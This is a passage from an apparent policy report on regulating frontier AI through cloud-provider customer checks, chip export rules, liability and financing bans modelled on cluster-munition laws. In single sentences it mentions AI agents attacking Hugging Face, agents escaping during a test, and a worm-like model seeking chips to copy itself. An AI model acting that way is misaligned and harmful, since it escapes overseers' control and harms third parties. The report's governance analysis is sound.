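Even an exact total of a customer's computation doesn't show how much went into one model. Egan and Heim note that developers also use rented chips for experiments and improvements, so their total use may be two to four times what it took to train the finished model. A customer that used 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations might therefore have trained a model with only 4–8 × 10²⁵. If a customer's total is below the threshold, a provider can be confident that the customer has not trained a model above it on that provider's chips. If the total is above the threshold, the provider needs more information to show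 that the customer trained a single model of that size.

A developer could avoid the threshold by splitting its work between providers. If it rented 25,000 chips from each of two providers, each would count about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs needed chips in the same place, which would make it hard to use two providers at once. But the developer could train with one provider for the first 45 days, then copy the unfinished model to the other and continue there. Splitting work isn't necessarily suspicious. Anthropic has large contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so no single provider can work out Anthropic's total from the bills it sends.

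Providers could detect a developer that rents from several of them by comparing their customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so Egan and Heim want the antitrust authorities to publish guidance on what is allowed. The authorities have already said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The method would fail if the developer rented from each provider through a different shell company, unless both providers discovered who owned the shell companies.

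Companies that own their chips are a bigger gap, because they have no outside provider to check them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these companies. Egan and Heim are open to this, but think it would probably need new legal authority. Data centre operators at Google or Meta would then have to check on their own colleagues. They would have excellent information but little independence, so a regulator would probably have to inspect their records itself.

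### How the know-your-customer scheme would work

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the government would set a threshold of total computation and revise it regularly. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. A cloud company would usually know from the contract that a customer was going to cross the threshold, because orders this large require negotiation. If the contract didn't make this clear, the company would track the customer's use and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.

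With a threshold of 10²⁶, those warnings would come after about 29 and 46 days in the 50,000-chip example. The provider would then have 12 days to finish its checks. If it hadn't finished by day 58, it would have to cut the customer off. In the version split between two providers, each would reach 78% of the threshold, so both would get only the first warning. A legislature could make splitting harder by requiring providers to compare customers after the first warning.

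The provider would begin with the customer's company documents, directors and managers. It would identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25% of it, and check the answers against government registries. It would then ask what the customer planned to use the computing power for and whether it planned to rent any of it to others. The provider would keep records of all this and watch for signs that the customer was doing something other than what it had stated, such as training a model when it had said it would only run one.

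The provider would report customers that matched a high-risk profile written by the government. Egan and Heim suggest warning signs such as appearing on a sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, asking for far more computing power than leading models need, or having money from an unclear source. A customer that couldn't explain its funding might lose access to the chips, so the provider would in effect be checking the developer's financiers too. But it would learn little about most shareholders. For example, a fund that owned 8% of a developer would be below the 25% limit and not normally count as a beneficial owner.

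Most of the warning signs would not help a provider recognize a dangerous project at a respectable company. OpenAI, for example, would have passed any ordinary identity check before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Egan and Heim suggest that the government could add safety rules later, and that a provider could then refuse to serve a developer until the developer confirmed that it followed them. The provider would check only that the developer had given this confirmation.

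The identity check might be more useful against an AI system that tried to rent computing power for itself. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more chips so it can copy itself. It would have no registered company or human owner to show the provider, though it might be able to steal or buy someone else's identity.

A duty like this also needs serious penalties. Egan and Heim point to the Bank Secrecy Act, the American law that makes banks report large cash transactions. Regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. A penalty that size would hardly deter a cloud company today. If a provider stood to make $50 million from a customer that would fail the checks, and regulators caught one violation in five, the penalty would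 have to exceed $250 million to make the business unprofitable. Egan and Heim also suggest letting the government order a provider to stop serving a customer, and rewarding employees who report violations.

### The first American attempts

The United States first tried to regulate cloud companies by requiring them to identify foreign customers. In 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of people opening accounts, mainly to combat cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers that trained highly capable models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry this out. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the scheme would not cover American customers, and recommended extending it to any that used frontier-scale computing.

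California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have imposed duties on operators of computing clusters, but the governor vetoed it.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The rule now in force is based on export controls, which let the government forbid sales of sensitive goods to particular countries or buyers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as new data centres there began serving Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, had advised that renting out computing power was not an export because the provider sent the customer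 no goods, software or technology.

The bureau changed its policy in November 2026 with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but the bureau is still accepting comments and could amend it.

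The bureau measures computing power by the combined performance of the chips and sets the limit at 12 million points. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed and utilization assumed in the earlier example, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model, but only those of certain nationalities. An American company could train a highly dangerous model on 50,000 chips without triggering the limit.

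Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 1,000 H100 chips to a company registered in Singapore whose parent is in Beijing. The rental exceeds the limit, and the rule covers the customer because of where its parent is. An exporter that knows about the arrangement needs a licence to send the data centre more chips. The data centre can also violate the rule without importing anything. If it already owned the chips and had been renting them to a Norwegian university, switching them to the Singapore company would count as a transfer that needs a licence.

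The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, but the bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a violation if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Exporters therefore have much less to gain from not asking questions than suppliers do in an ordinary aiding-and-abetting case. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. The checks can extend beyond the data centre's direct customers, since one of them might be training a model for a Chinese company.

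The bureau has also tried to stop companies from splitting their rentals by adding together chips in separate data centres if they share work as a unified whole. A single training run spread over three sites would probably meet this test. Three separate copies of a finished model, each answering its own users, might not, so a Chinese company could perhaps run a popular chatbot from several small rentals. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

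Data centres that already rent significant computing power to the covered companies have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one could face restrictions on future chip purchases. The bureau also threatens to impose a temporary export ban on foreign companies that help others evade the rule, or to add them to the Entity List, the government's list of restricted foreign companies. For a data centre that plans to expand, losing its supply of American chips could easily be worse than a fine.

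Some companies may also have broken export rules through past rentals, because the bureau now maintains that a 2023 restriction on exporting chips "for" a Chinese company already covered certain rentals. According to WilmerHale, one example is a data centre that rents more than half its computing power to such a company, and the bureau wants businesses that broke the restriction to report themselves. National Law Review notes that the bureau's interpretation will surprise many companies, because the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention rented computing power.

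Nvidia has adopted a limit for its own customers that is similar to the new rule but much looser. It will no longer sell AI chips to buyers that rent more than 50% of their processors to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A data centre with 50,000 H100 chips could rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company and stay within Nvidia's limit, but it would need a licence under the new rule.

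### The Remote Access Security Act

The bureau may not have had the authority to make all of this rule. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought the existing statute was not enough. A data centre accused of breaking the rule could cite that support to argue that the bureau exceeded its powers.

That bill is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Wise 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). It would let the bureau regulate foreign access to controlled items over the internet, require licences for it and impose penalties. The bureau could use this power only if it determined that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to American security or foreign policy. The bill doesn't require the chips to be abroad, so it could also cover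 a Chinese company that rents chips located in Texas.

The text passed by the U.S. House of Representatives covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". A cloud company that carelessly failed to notice that a customer had a Chinese parent company could therefore face civil penalties. The bill does not change the standard for criminal liability, so prosecutors would still have to prove the intent that current law requires.

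The Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act by mid-November. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three other chip bills, but not this one, to the annual defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### What a broken duty would mean in court

A duty to check customers could also help victims sue for negligence. Suppose a statute requires cloud companies to verify who owns a customer before renting it 10,000 chips. A company skips the check, and the customer turns out to be a front for criminals, who use the chips to attack a hospital. The hospital could use the skipped check as evidence that the company was careless. It could also argue that the statute created the kind of duty that Douglas Lamm's negligence claim against State Street lacked.

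The hospital would still have to prove that the missing check made a difference. This should be fairly easy if a quick search of a company registry would have exposed the criminals. But if they had taken over a respectable company with genuine papers, the check would have found nothing, so skipping it would not have caused the attack. The same problem would arise if the customer was an honest developer whose AI agents escaped during a test.

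A court might also ask whom the duty was meant to protect. The November 2026 rule is meant to protect national security, so a data centre could argue that breaking the rule has nothing to do with the care it owes a hospital. This argument would be weaker under a statute that required providers to look for dangerous training runs. The legislature could avoid the dispute by stating whether injured people may rely on the duty.

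A provider that had done every required check could use its records as good evidence that it took reasonable care, but they might not be a complete defence. If a hospital had phoned during an attack and the provider had ignored the call, a court could still find the provider negligent. A statute could give providers more certainty by protecting those that check honestly and act on what they find, as the 1996 Superfund amendment protects lenders that inspect a polluted site.

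That protection would be especially important for a provider that reports a suspicious customer. If the provider keeps the chips running while the regulator investigates, a victim may use the report as evidence that the provider knew about the wrongdoing. If it switches them off, the customer may sue for breach of contract. A statute could solve this by giving the regulator a short deadline to decide and protecting the provider while it waits. Any protection should end if the provider learns that an attack is under way.

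Compute providers' records could also help victims of an accident sue the developer. Heim and colleagues expect such records to help investigators trace a faulty AI system and find out who was responsible for it. This could matter a good deal if the developer had kept poor records or gone out of business.

### Privacy, cost and customers abroad

Cloud customers have good reasons to object to closer monitoring. Their code and data are valuable, and some providers sell services designed to hide both even from the provider. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only identity documents and figures that providers already use for billing. Heim and colleagues add that it concerns few companies, whose business records usually have less legal protection than personal data.

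This is a good answer for a scheme that only identifies customers and counts their computation, but it is less convincing if the government wants to know whether a model is dangerous. Heim and colleagues hope that secure hardware will eventually let customers prove particular facts, such as which data they used, without revealing anything else. Until then, a legislature that wants better safety information will have to accept some loss of confidentiality or get the information directly from developers.

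Cost is a reasonable worry. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $274.1 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022. But banks have to check millions of customers, whereas Egan and Heim expected their threshold to cover only a handful of models at first. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 50,000 chips for 90 days would cost $216 million, and a $100,000 check would add about 0.05%. For a customer renting 750 chips for the same period, the check would add about 3%. The low limit in the November rule makes cost a more serious concern, even if smaller customers are cheaper to check.

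The most serious objection is that customers might move to countries with weaker rules. Egan and Heim acknowledge that this could happen if the United States acted alone, and could eventually weaken American cloud companies. They would start with an agreement among allies and later create an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. They also point out that the United States could refuse to supply chips to countries that didn't cooperate. The November rule already partly uses this power, because it applies to American-controlled chips wherever they are.

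However, moving the rules abroad doesn't remove the incentive to avoid American chips. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese customers, partly because it would encourage China to develop its own. They preferred to restrict only listed companies that wanted frontier-scale computing, since a provider can observe and switch off rented chips but can't recall chips it has sold. The bureau's rule allows small rentals and lets larger customers apply for licences, but it covers many more companies than Egan and Heim recommended. If a Chinese developer responds by building a data centre with Chinese chips, it will have no American supplier to check it or cut it off.

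## How bans on financing weapons are written and enforced

Eleven countries forbid some or all financing of cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells and rockets that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of the smaller explosives fail to go off on landing and can kill people years later. The eleven laws are the best-developed model for a ban on financing dangerous AI, and some have been in force long enough for their weaknesses to be clear.

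Most of these laws build on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty whose members promise never to use, make, acquire, store or transfer the weapons. In September 2026 it had 112 members, and another 12 countries had signed but not ratified it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). The United States, Russia and China have not joined.

### Does a ban on assistance cover investment?

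The treaty also forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do these things. The article containing this rule doesn't mention money, and members disagree about whether investing in a manufacturer counts as assistance. ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, an annual survey by campaigners for the ban, lists 38 countries that think it does, including Australia, Canada, France, Mexico, Norway and the United Kingdom. Germany, Japan and Sweden disagree.

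The eleven countries with financing laws are Belgium, Ireland, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Samoa, Spain and Switzerland. None of them is among the 38, so 49 of the 124 members and signatories have opposed such investment in one of these two ways. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2024) told a meeting of members that a majority seemed to agree with its reading. On investment, there is a majority only among the countries that have expressed a view.

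The case for the broad reading is that a factory needs capital as much as steel, and that members promised not to assist production under any circumstances. But the treaty names many activities and leaves out finance, and someone who buys existing shares from another investor gives the manufacturer no money. The broad reading is therefore convincing for a new loan that pays for a production line, but much less so for second-hand shares.

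Countries also interpret the word "assist" inconsistently. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom apply it strictly to investors, but think another article can override it when their soldiers fight alongside countries that use cluster munitions. Germany and Sweden apply it strictly to joint military operations but leniently to investment.

The treaty binds governments, so a bank can be punished only under national law. In 2015 members agreed that countries "may wish to consider" banning investment in manufacturers, and in 2021 they adopted a plan that encourages such laws. Campaigners counted eleven countries with these laws in both 2018 and 2025. The treaty has come under strain since Lithuania left in March 2025. This was the first withdrawal from any humanitarian treaty that bans a whole class of weapons, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the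 implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026). A legislature that wants to stop banks from funding a type of AI should ban that funding explicitly, because a ban on assisting developers would probably start the same argument.

### Five national laws compared

The table compares five of the laws. The Swiss entry reflects the act as it stood in September 2023. The other entries are based on *Countries' best practices* (2018), a review by Stop Explosive Investments, a campaign of the Dutch peace organization PAX. Those laws may have changed since.

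| Country | What it bans | Financing that counts | Mental element | Index funds | Supervisor | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Funding nuclear, biological, chemical or cluster weapons, or anti-personnel mines | Loans and gifts for the weapon; shares and bonds only if they circumvent that ban | Wilful; accepting a possibility is not enough | No special rule | State Secretariat for Economic Affairs | Five years in prison or a monetary penalty |
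| Belgium | Funding companies involved with cluster submunitions or anti-personnel mines | Credit, bank guarantees, and securities bought for the financier's own account | None stated | Exempt if the fund's rules require it to follow an index | None named | Five years in prison and €25,000 |
| Netherlands | Funding companies that make, sell or distribute cluster munitions or essential parts | Loans, securities and unlisted stakes | None stated; firms must take "adequate measures" | Exempt if these companies are under 5% of the index | Authority for the Financial Markets | €1 million |
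| Luxembourg | Funding cluster munitions | Not defined | Knowledge | No special rule | None named | Ten years in prison and €1 million |
| New Zealand | Funding the development or production of cluster munitions | Assets of every kind | Intention or knowledge that the money will pay for this | No special rule | None named | Seven years in prison and NZ$500,000 |

The most important difference between these laws is whether they ban funding the company or only the weapon. Suppose a manufacturer earns 1% of its revenue from cluster munitions and asks for a general loan of €500 million. A Dutch bank can't make the loan, but a New Zealand bank perhaps can, unless it knows or intends that some of the money will pay for the munitions. Stop Explosive Investments points out that the New Zealand law is unclear on this.

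The campaign argues that only a ban on funding the whole company will work, because a company can move money between its activities. In 2018 the campaign knew of no loan made specifically to produce cluster munitions, and manufacturers could use general loans instead. A law that banned only loans for the weapon itself would therefore prohibit something lenders apparently weren't doing.

Even the Belgian and Dutch laws exempt financing for projects unrelated to the weapons. A bank may lend €100 million for a truck factory if it has some assurance, such as a written statement from the company, that the money will not go to cluster munitions. But if the company would have built the factory anyway, the loan frees €100 million of the company's own money that it can spend on munitions.

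The Dutch law also covers any company that owns more than half of a manufacturer. The government explained that a manufacturer could otherwise put its munitions business in a subsidiary and raise money through the parent. The law applies only to financial institutions operating in the Netherlands, not to their foreign subsidiaries. New Zealand's law applies to its citizens and companies even when they operate abroad.

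The Dutch ban has a large gap for index funds, which buy whatever shares or bonds are in a published index. It exempts these funds if cluster munition manufacturers make up less than 5% of the index. If they make up 3%, a €10 billion fund that follows the index can hold €300 million of their shares. Stop Explosive Investments says that such companies usually make up less than 5% of an index or fund, so the exception covers most of these holdings. The exception means managers don't have to abandon a standard index over a few companies, though they could follow a version that excludes them.

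The first draft of Luxembourg's ban on financing cluster munitions didn't require financiers to know that their money was connected to the weapons. In 2008, the country's associations of banks and investment funds asked for the word "knowingly" to be added, because a bank could never completely rule out a connection between a client or payment and cluster munitions. The concern is reasonable, but the change also gives banks a reason not to investigate. Dutch institutions have less reason to avoid checking because they must take adequate measures to avoid forbidden investments, and failing to check may break that rule.

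Ireland's ban on financing covers only certain public money. Spain bans financing "by any means", but Stop Explosive Investments found no specific penalty for it in the criminal code and doubted that prosecutors could enforce the ban.

### Direct and indirect financing in Swiss law

Switzerland's rules are especially useful for AI because they separate direct from indirect financing. They are in Articles 8b and 8c of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *War Mat Act* (1996), and took effect in February 2013. Article 8b bans direct financing, which means giving credit, loans, gifts or similar benefits to cover the costs of developing, making or acquiring a prohibited weapon. Article 8c defines indirect financing as taking a stake in a company that does any of these things, or buying its bonds or other investment products, and bans it only where it circumvents the ban on direct financing.

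Suppose a foreign manufacturer of trucks and cluster munitions asks a Swiss bank for a loan of 50 million francs to build a production line for the munitions. This loan is direct financing because it covers the cost of making a prohibited weapon. The loan agreement would probably also prove that the bank knew what it was paying for.

If the manufacturer instead asks for 500 million francs for general corporate purposes, the bank can probably lend it legally. If 2% of the company's spending went to cluster munitions, about 10 million francs of the loan would in effect support them, but the bank wouldn't be lending for that purpose. Article 8c doesn't seem to apply either, because its definition of indirect financing leaves out ordinary loans.

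The bank would be at greater legal risk if the loan's general purpose were a pretence, for example if the bank refused the 50 million franc project loan but added the same amount to a general loan on the understanding that the manufacturer would build the line. A court could reasonably treat the added amount as direct financing, since Article 8b depends on what the money is for.

A bond purchase counts as indirect financing. But a pension fund that buys 20 million francs of the manufacturer's bonds to earn interest commits no offence, even if it knows about the cluster munitions, because it isn't circumventing the ban on direct financing. A bank would commit an offence if it refused the project loan and then agreed to buy a special issue of bonds that paid for the same production line.

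In the German text of Article 8c passed by the Swiss Federal Assembly, the phrase "umgangen werden soll" points to an intention to circumvent, and the French text refers to the aim pursued. The English version might suggest that unplanned circumvention is enough, but it is only a translation, whereas the German and French versions are law. Prosecutors therefore have to prove why an investor bought the bonds, which is hard if the investor could also have bought them for the return.

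The criminal provisions create another obstacle. Swiss law normally treats people as acting wilfully if they realize that something may happen and accept it. The act makes an exception for financing, so a banker who suspects that a loan will pay for cluster munitions and approves it anyway commits no offence. Financing cluster munitions also carries a maximum of five years in prison, compared with ten for wilfully assisting in making them. A prosecutor might try to charge a lender with assistance instead, but a court could well conclude that the legislature meant the financing articles to govern lenders.

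In 2014 a member of the Swiss parliament's lower house proposed extending the ban to all investment in manufacturers of prohibited weapons. The government opposed the motion because it went beyond preventing circumvention, and in 2016 the house rejected it, knowingly leaving the gap in place. If a ban on financing dangerous AI used the same wording, it would still allow most general loans to developers and most purchases of their shares and bonds.

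### How governments have enforced the laws

A bank can't easily obey a ban on funding certain companies without knowing which companies it covers. Belgium's law gave the government about a year to publish a list of manufacturers, their majority owners and the funds that invested in them. More than a decade later, in 2018, the responsible minister still hadn't published it. Luxembourg's foreign minister proposed an ethics council to check the state's own investments, but it didn't exist by 2018 either.

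The Dutch system looks more practical. The Authority for the Financial Markets worked with the financial industry to produce a regularly updated list of manufacturers, which it calls a risk radar. The Authority investigates when an institution invests in a company on the list. Institutions are still responsible for avoiding manufacturers missing from the list, so they have some reason to do their own research.

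Swiss authorities planned to check compliance only when they had grounds to suspect a violation. Police, customs officers and licensing officials must report any offence they discover to the Attorney General, but the act places no such duty on banks. Customs officers who may notice a shipment of submunitions are unlikely to learn why a fund bought a bond.

It is hard to tell how often anyone has been punished. Stop Explosive Investments discussed the enforcement of all eleven laws without mentioning a prosecution, but it was reviewing how governments had written their laws and didn't claim to have searched court records. The omission is therefore weak evidence that there were no cases.

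Campaigners have done some of the monitoring. PAX has published lists of banks and funds that invest in cluster munition manufacturers, which helps customers and journalists put pressure on those investors. The number of names on such a list is a poor measure of success because it depends on which companies still make the weapons. If 40 funds own shares in one manufacturer and it stops production, all 40 can drop off the list while keeping their shares.

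ICBL-CMC lists 17 countries where some financial institutions have acted to stop investing in manufacturers of cluster munitions. Nine of these countries have no law that explicitly bans such investment, including Germany, Japan and Sweden, whose governments don't think the Convention on Cluster Munitions requires one. Ireland's national pension fund decided to withdraw €27 million from six manufacturers before the country had joined the treaty or passed its law. Many investors evidently avoided cluster munitions for reasons other than fear of prosecution. The number of countries is a rough measure, though, because it doesn't show how many institutions acted in each or how much they sold.

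### Why Textron stopped making cluster munitions

Textron Systems, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, ended production in 2016. ICBL-CMC attributes this partly to questions from financial institutions that wanted to keep prohibited weapons out of their investments. That is plausible, but campaigners who had urged investors to ask those questions have an interest in believing the questions worked.

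Weak demand is another likely explanation for Textron's exit. The American government last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, so by 2016 Textron presumably depended on foreign buyers. A company with few orders loses little by dropping a product that troubles its investors. Investor pressure may have contributed to Textron's decision, but its exit doesn't show that pressure alone would stop a company from making a profitable product.

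The evidence is better for Singapore Technologies Engineering, which announced in 2015 that it no longer made cluster munitions. Its president wrote to PAX that the company made this decision partly because investors often asked about its position. This account comes from the person who ran the company, although he too had a reason to tell campaigners what they wanted to hear.

ICBL-CMC also credits investors' questions with helping to persuade Orbital ATK, an American company, to stop making a rocket motor for Textron's weapon. The motor had no other use, so Orbital ATK had no buyer once Textron stopped making the weapon. The two exits therefore count as one piece of evidence that investors had influence.

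Elbit Systems bought Israel's last known manufacturer of cluster munitions in 2018 and confirmed two years later that it had stopped making them. In September 2025, however, Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of that year's survey. Governments that want a weapon can apparently still find a manufacturer after a large private company stops making it.

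Production also seemed to return in Poland and Romania. Both were still indicating in 2025 that they had no active production, but a year later Human Rights Watch reported evidence of it in both, as well as in Israel and six other countries. None of the nine belongs to the treaty. The survey has found no confirmed production in any member country since the treaty took effect in 2010, but it can't show how much of that is due to financing laws, because members also ban production itself.

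### What would be different for AI

These laws depend on inspectors being able to recognize the banned product. An expert can take apart a cluster shell and find the submunitions inside. Most of the shell's specialized parts have no other use, so legislators can include them without affecting ordinary businesses. The Dutch law covers essential parts but explicitly excludes those with both civilian and military uses. If a ban on financing dangerous AI had the same exclusion, it would leave out chips and data centres, which account for much of the cost, because developers also use them for permitted models.

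Cluster munitions also have few manufacturers, so a regulator can keep a short list of them. This feature might carry over to AI better than the others, since there are few frontier developers. A list of developers would be easy to write but might go out of date quickly, because a company with enough chips could move from a permitted training run to a prohibited one without building anything. A munitions company needs a new production line before it can make cluster shells.

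Investors had more influence over companies that could afford to stop making the weapons. Textron had other products to sell, but Anthropic's business is almost entirely developing and selling AI models. If a financing ban covered only a few extreme systems, Anthropic could give those up and keep its other models. It would probably resist much harder if the ban covered frontier models in general, because investors would then be asking it to abandon most of its business.

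Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company together make up far more than 5% of the main American share indexes. If a law treated all four as prohibited developers, the Dutch exception for index funds wouldn't cover funds that follow those indexes, and millions of savers would have to move their money. A legislature could avoid that by exempting every index fund, as Belgium did, but the ban would then not apply to a large share of the developers' investors.

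A ban on direct financing might accomplish more in AI than it has for cluster munitions. Loans for a particular data centre or batch of chips, and Broadcom's notes for Anthropic's chip leases, resemble the project loan that Article 8b forbids. But the lender may not know what models the tenant will train, and under the Swiss rule a lender that only suspects they will be dangerous commits no offence by lending.

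## The United States ban on investing in some Chinese AI

American law already forbids some financing of AI. Since January 2, 2025, the Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program, set out in Part 850 of its regulations, has barred Americans from buying stakes in Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems, but they may usually still lend to them. This is almost the reverse of Swiss law. The program identifies the forbidden investments partly by how much computation a developer used to train its AI and partly by what the AI is for.

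President Biden ordered the restrictions in August 2023 on national security grounds, because American investors bring Chinese companies advice and contacts as well as money, and these could help China's armed forces and intelligence services. The rule isn't meant to prevent accidents. It applies to Chinese developers regardless of how careful they are, and it doesn't cover American developers.

### Who must obey the rule, and which companies count as Chinese

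The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) binds American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law, and anyone in the United States. It doesn't directly bind those companies' foreign subsidiaries, but an American parent must take all reasonable steps to stop a subsidiary from making a prohibited investment, and must report any investment by the subsidiary that is allowed but notifiable. An adviser who manages a foreign fund counts as its parent, even if others supplied all the money.

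An American who works for a foreign investor can also break the rule. Suppose a partner at a Singapore fund is an American citizen and votes to buy shares that an American fund couldn't buy. The fund hasn't broken the rule, but the partner has, by knowingly directing a prohibited transaction. To avoid this, the partner would have to stay out of the decision, the paperwork and the negotiations.

A company counts as Chinese if it is registered in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, or has its headquarters or main place of business there. It also counts if Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies together own at least half of it, so a developer registered and run in Singapore is covered if its Chinese founders own 60%. A holding company that does no AI work itself is covered if companies that do account for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending. A large Chinese group might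 therefore not be covered if a separate subsidiary does its AI work and accounts for only 10% of its business.

### Shares, loans and cloud contracts

The rule mainly restricts ownership. It covers buying shares or convertible notes, forming a joint venture, and setting up a new AI business in China. The restriction applies to the whole company, so if a developer has one prohibited system, an American fund can't buy newly issued private shares in it, even if the money will pay for something harmless.

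A loan, however large, counts only if it gives the lender a share of the profits, the right to appoint directors, or similar rights that normally belong to shareholders. If Anthropic were a Chinese company, the notes it can issue to Broadcom would probably be ordinary debt, but the convertible notes it gave Amazon would count as a stake.

The rule allows loans secured by a developer's shares, but a lender that takes possession of the shares after a default has acquired a stake. The rule makes an exception if the borrower pledged the shares before January 2, 2025, or if the lender didn't know at the outset that they were shares in a covered company. Other lenders may be unable to use their security after a default. The LSTA, a trade association for the American loan market, has drafted clauses on the rule for its members to put in credit and pledge agreements (*Outbound Investment Regulations*,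 2026).

Renting chips to a Chinese developer isn't on the list of covered transactions either. The rule could apply to a cloud company that accepted a convertible note as payment, as Google did from Character Technologies. It might also apply to one that built a data centre in China knowing that this would lead a Chinese company to start developing a covered system. Otherwise, renting out chips is a matter for the Commerce Department and its export rule of November 2026.

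Part 850 wouldn't stop an American bank from lending $1 billion to a Chinese developer that had trained a prohibited model, but it would stop an American fund from buying $100,000 of the developer's new private shares. This distinction makes some sense if the worry is about advice and contacts, which banks are less likely to provide. A law about dangerous models would have little reason to make it, because the developer could buy the same chips with a loan as with a shareholder's money.

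The rule also has an exception for publicly traded securities. The Treasury issued further guidance on it in December 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026). The exception fits the rule's purpose, because someone with a few listed shares is unlikely to advise the company's managers.

The rule also gives some protection to fund investors, whose passive money is an obvious weak point in any financing ban. A pension fund that invests in a venture fund as a limited partner (an investor with no role in managing the fund) doesn't count as buying the shares that the venture fund later buys. An American venture fund has to obey the rule itself. If the venture fund is foreign, the pension fund makes a covered investment only if it knew when it joined that the venture fund would probably invest in Chinese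 AI, chips or quantum technology, and the venture fund then makes a deal that the rule would cover if an American made it.

### Which AI systems count

The table shows the current tests for AI. Investors must report a notifiable investment to the Treasury within 30 days after the deal closes.

| Feature of the system | Investment prohibited | Investment allowed but notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²³ and up to 10²⁵ |
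| The same, if the training data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10²⁴ operations | More than 10²³ and up to 10²⁴ |
| Military use | The system's only designed use, or a use the developer intends | One of several designed uses, if the developer doesn't intend it |
| Government intelligence or mass surveillance | As for military use | As for military use |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | Not for this reason alone | If the developer intends this use |

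These thresholds are low for frontier AI. The 50,000 rented chips in the earlier example would perform 10²³ operations in less than an hour and a half and 10²⁵ in about six days. The ARCH Act's suggested threshold is ten times higher than 10²⁵. The lower limit for biological data reflects a concern about what a model might help someone make, and is probably the closest the rule comes to a safety test.

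A notifiable investment becomes prohibited if the developer is on certain government blacklists, such as the Entity List. The rule generally doesn't cover a company that only adapts another developer's model for its own internal work, unless it uses the model for purposes such as surveillance or controlling robots. It also doesn't cover a company that sells an app built on another developer's model, unless the company designs or substantially modifies the model itself.

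### What an investor has to find out

Under Part 850, an investor is treated as knowing a fact if it actually knows it, is aware that it is highly probable, or has reason to know it. The "reason to know" test makes the standard much stricter than the one in Douglas Lamm's case. The Treasury considers what the investor could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", so choosing not to ask does not protect an investor.

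The investor's lawyers should ask the developer how it trained its models and what it intends them for, and try to get the answers written into the contract as binding promises. They should also look for available non-public information, search public and commercial databases, and compare the results with what the developer told them. Evasive answers and a refusal to make promises are warning signs. The Treasury considers all of this, so a signed promise doesn't protect an investor who had good reason to doubt it.

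Suppose a developer tells a fund that its largest model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but the developer's technical report describes 10,000 chips running for 90 days. At the speed and utilization assumed earlier, that is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the limit. A fund that had the report would probably have had reason to know that the model exceeded the limit, even if it didn't do the multiplication.

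While the U.S. Treasury was writing the rule, investors complained that new Chinese regulations were making it harder to get information about Chinese companies. The Treasury replied that at least some investors would need to do no more than they normally do before a deal. This reply is more convincing for ownership than for training compute, which a developer can keep secret and an investor normally cannot measure.

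### A stake in a developer that later crosses the threshold

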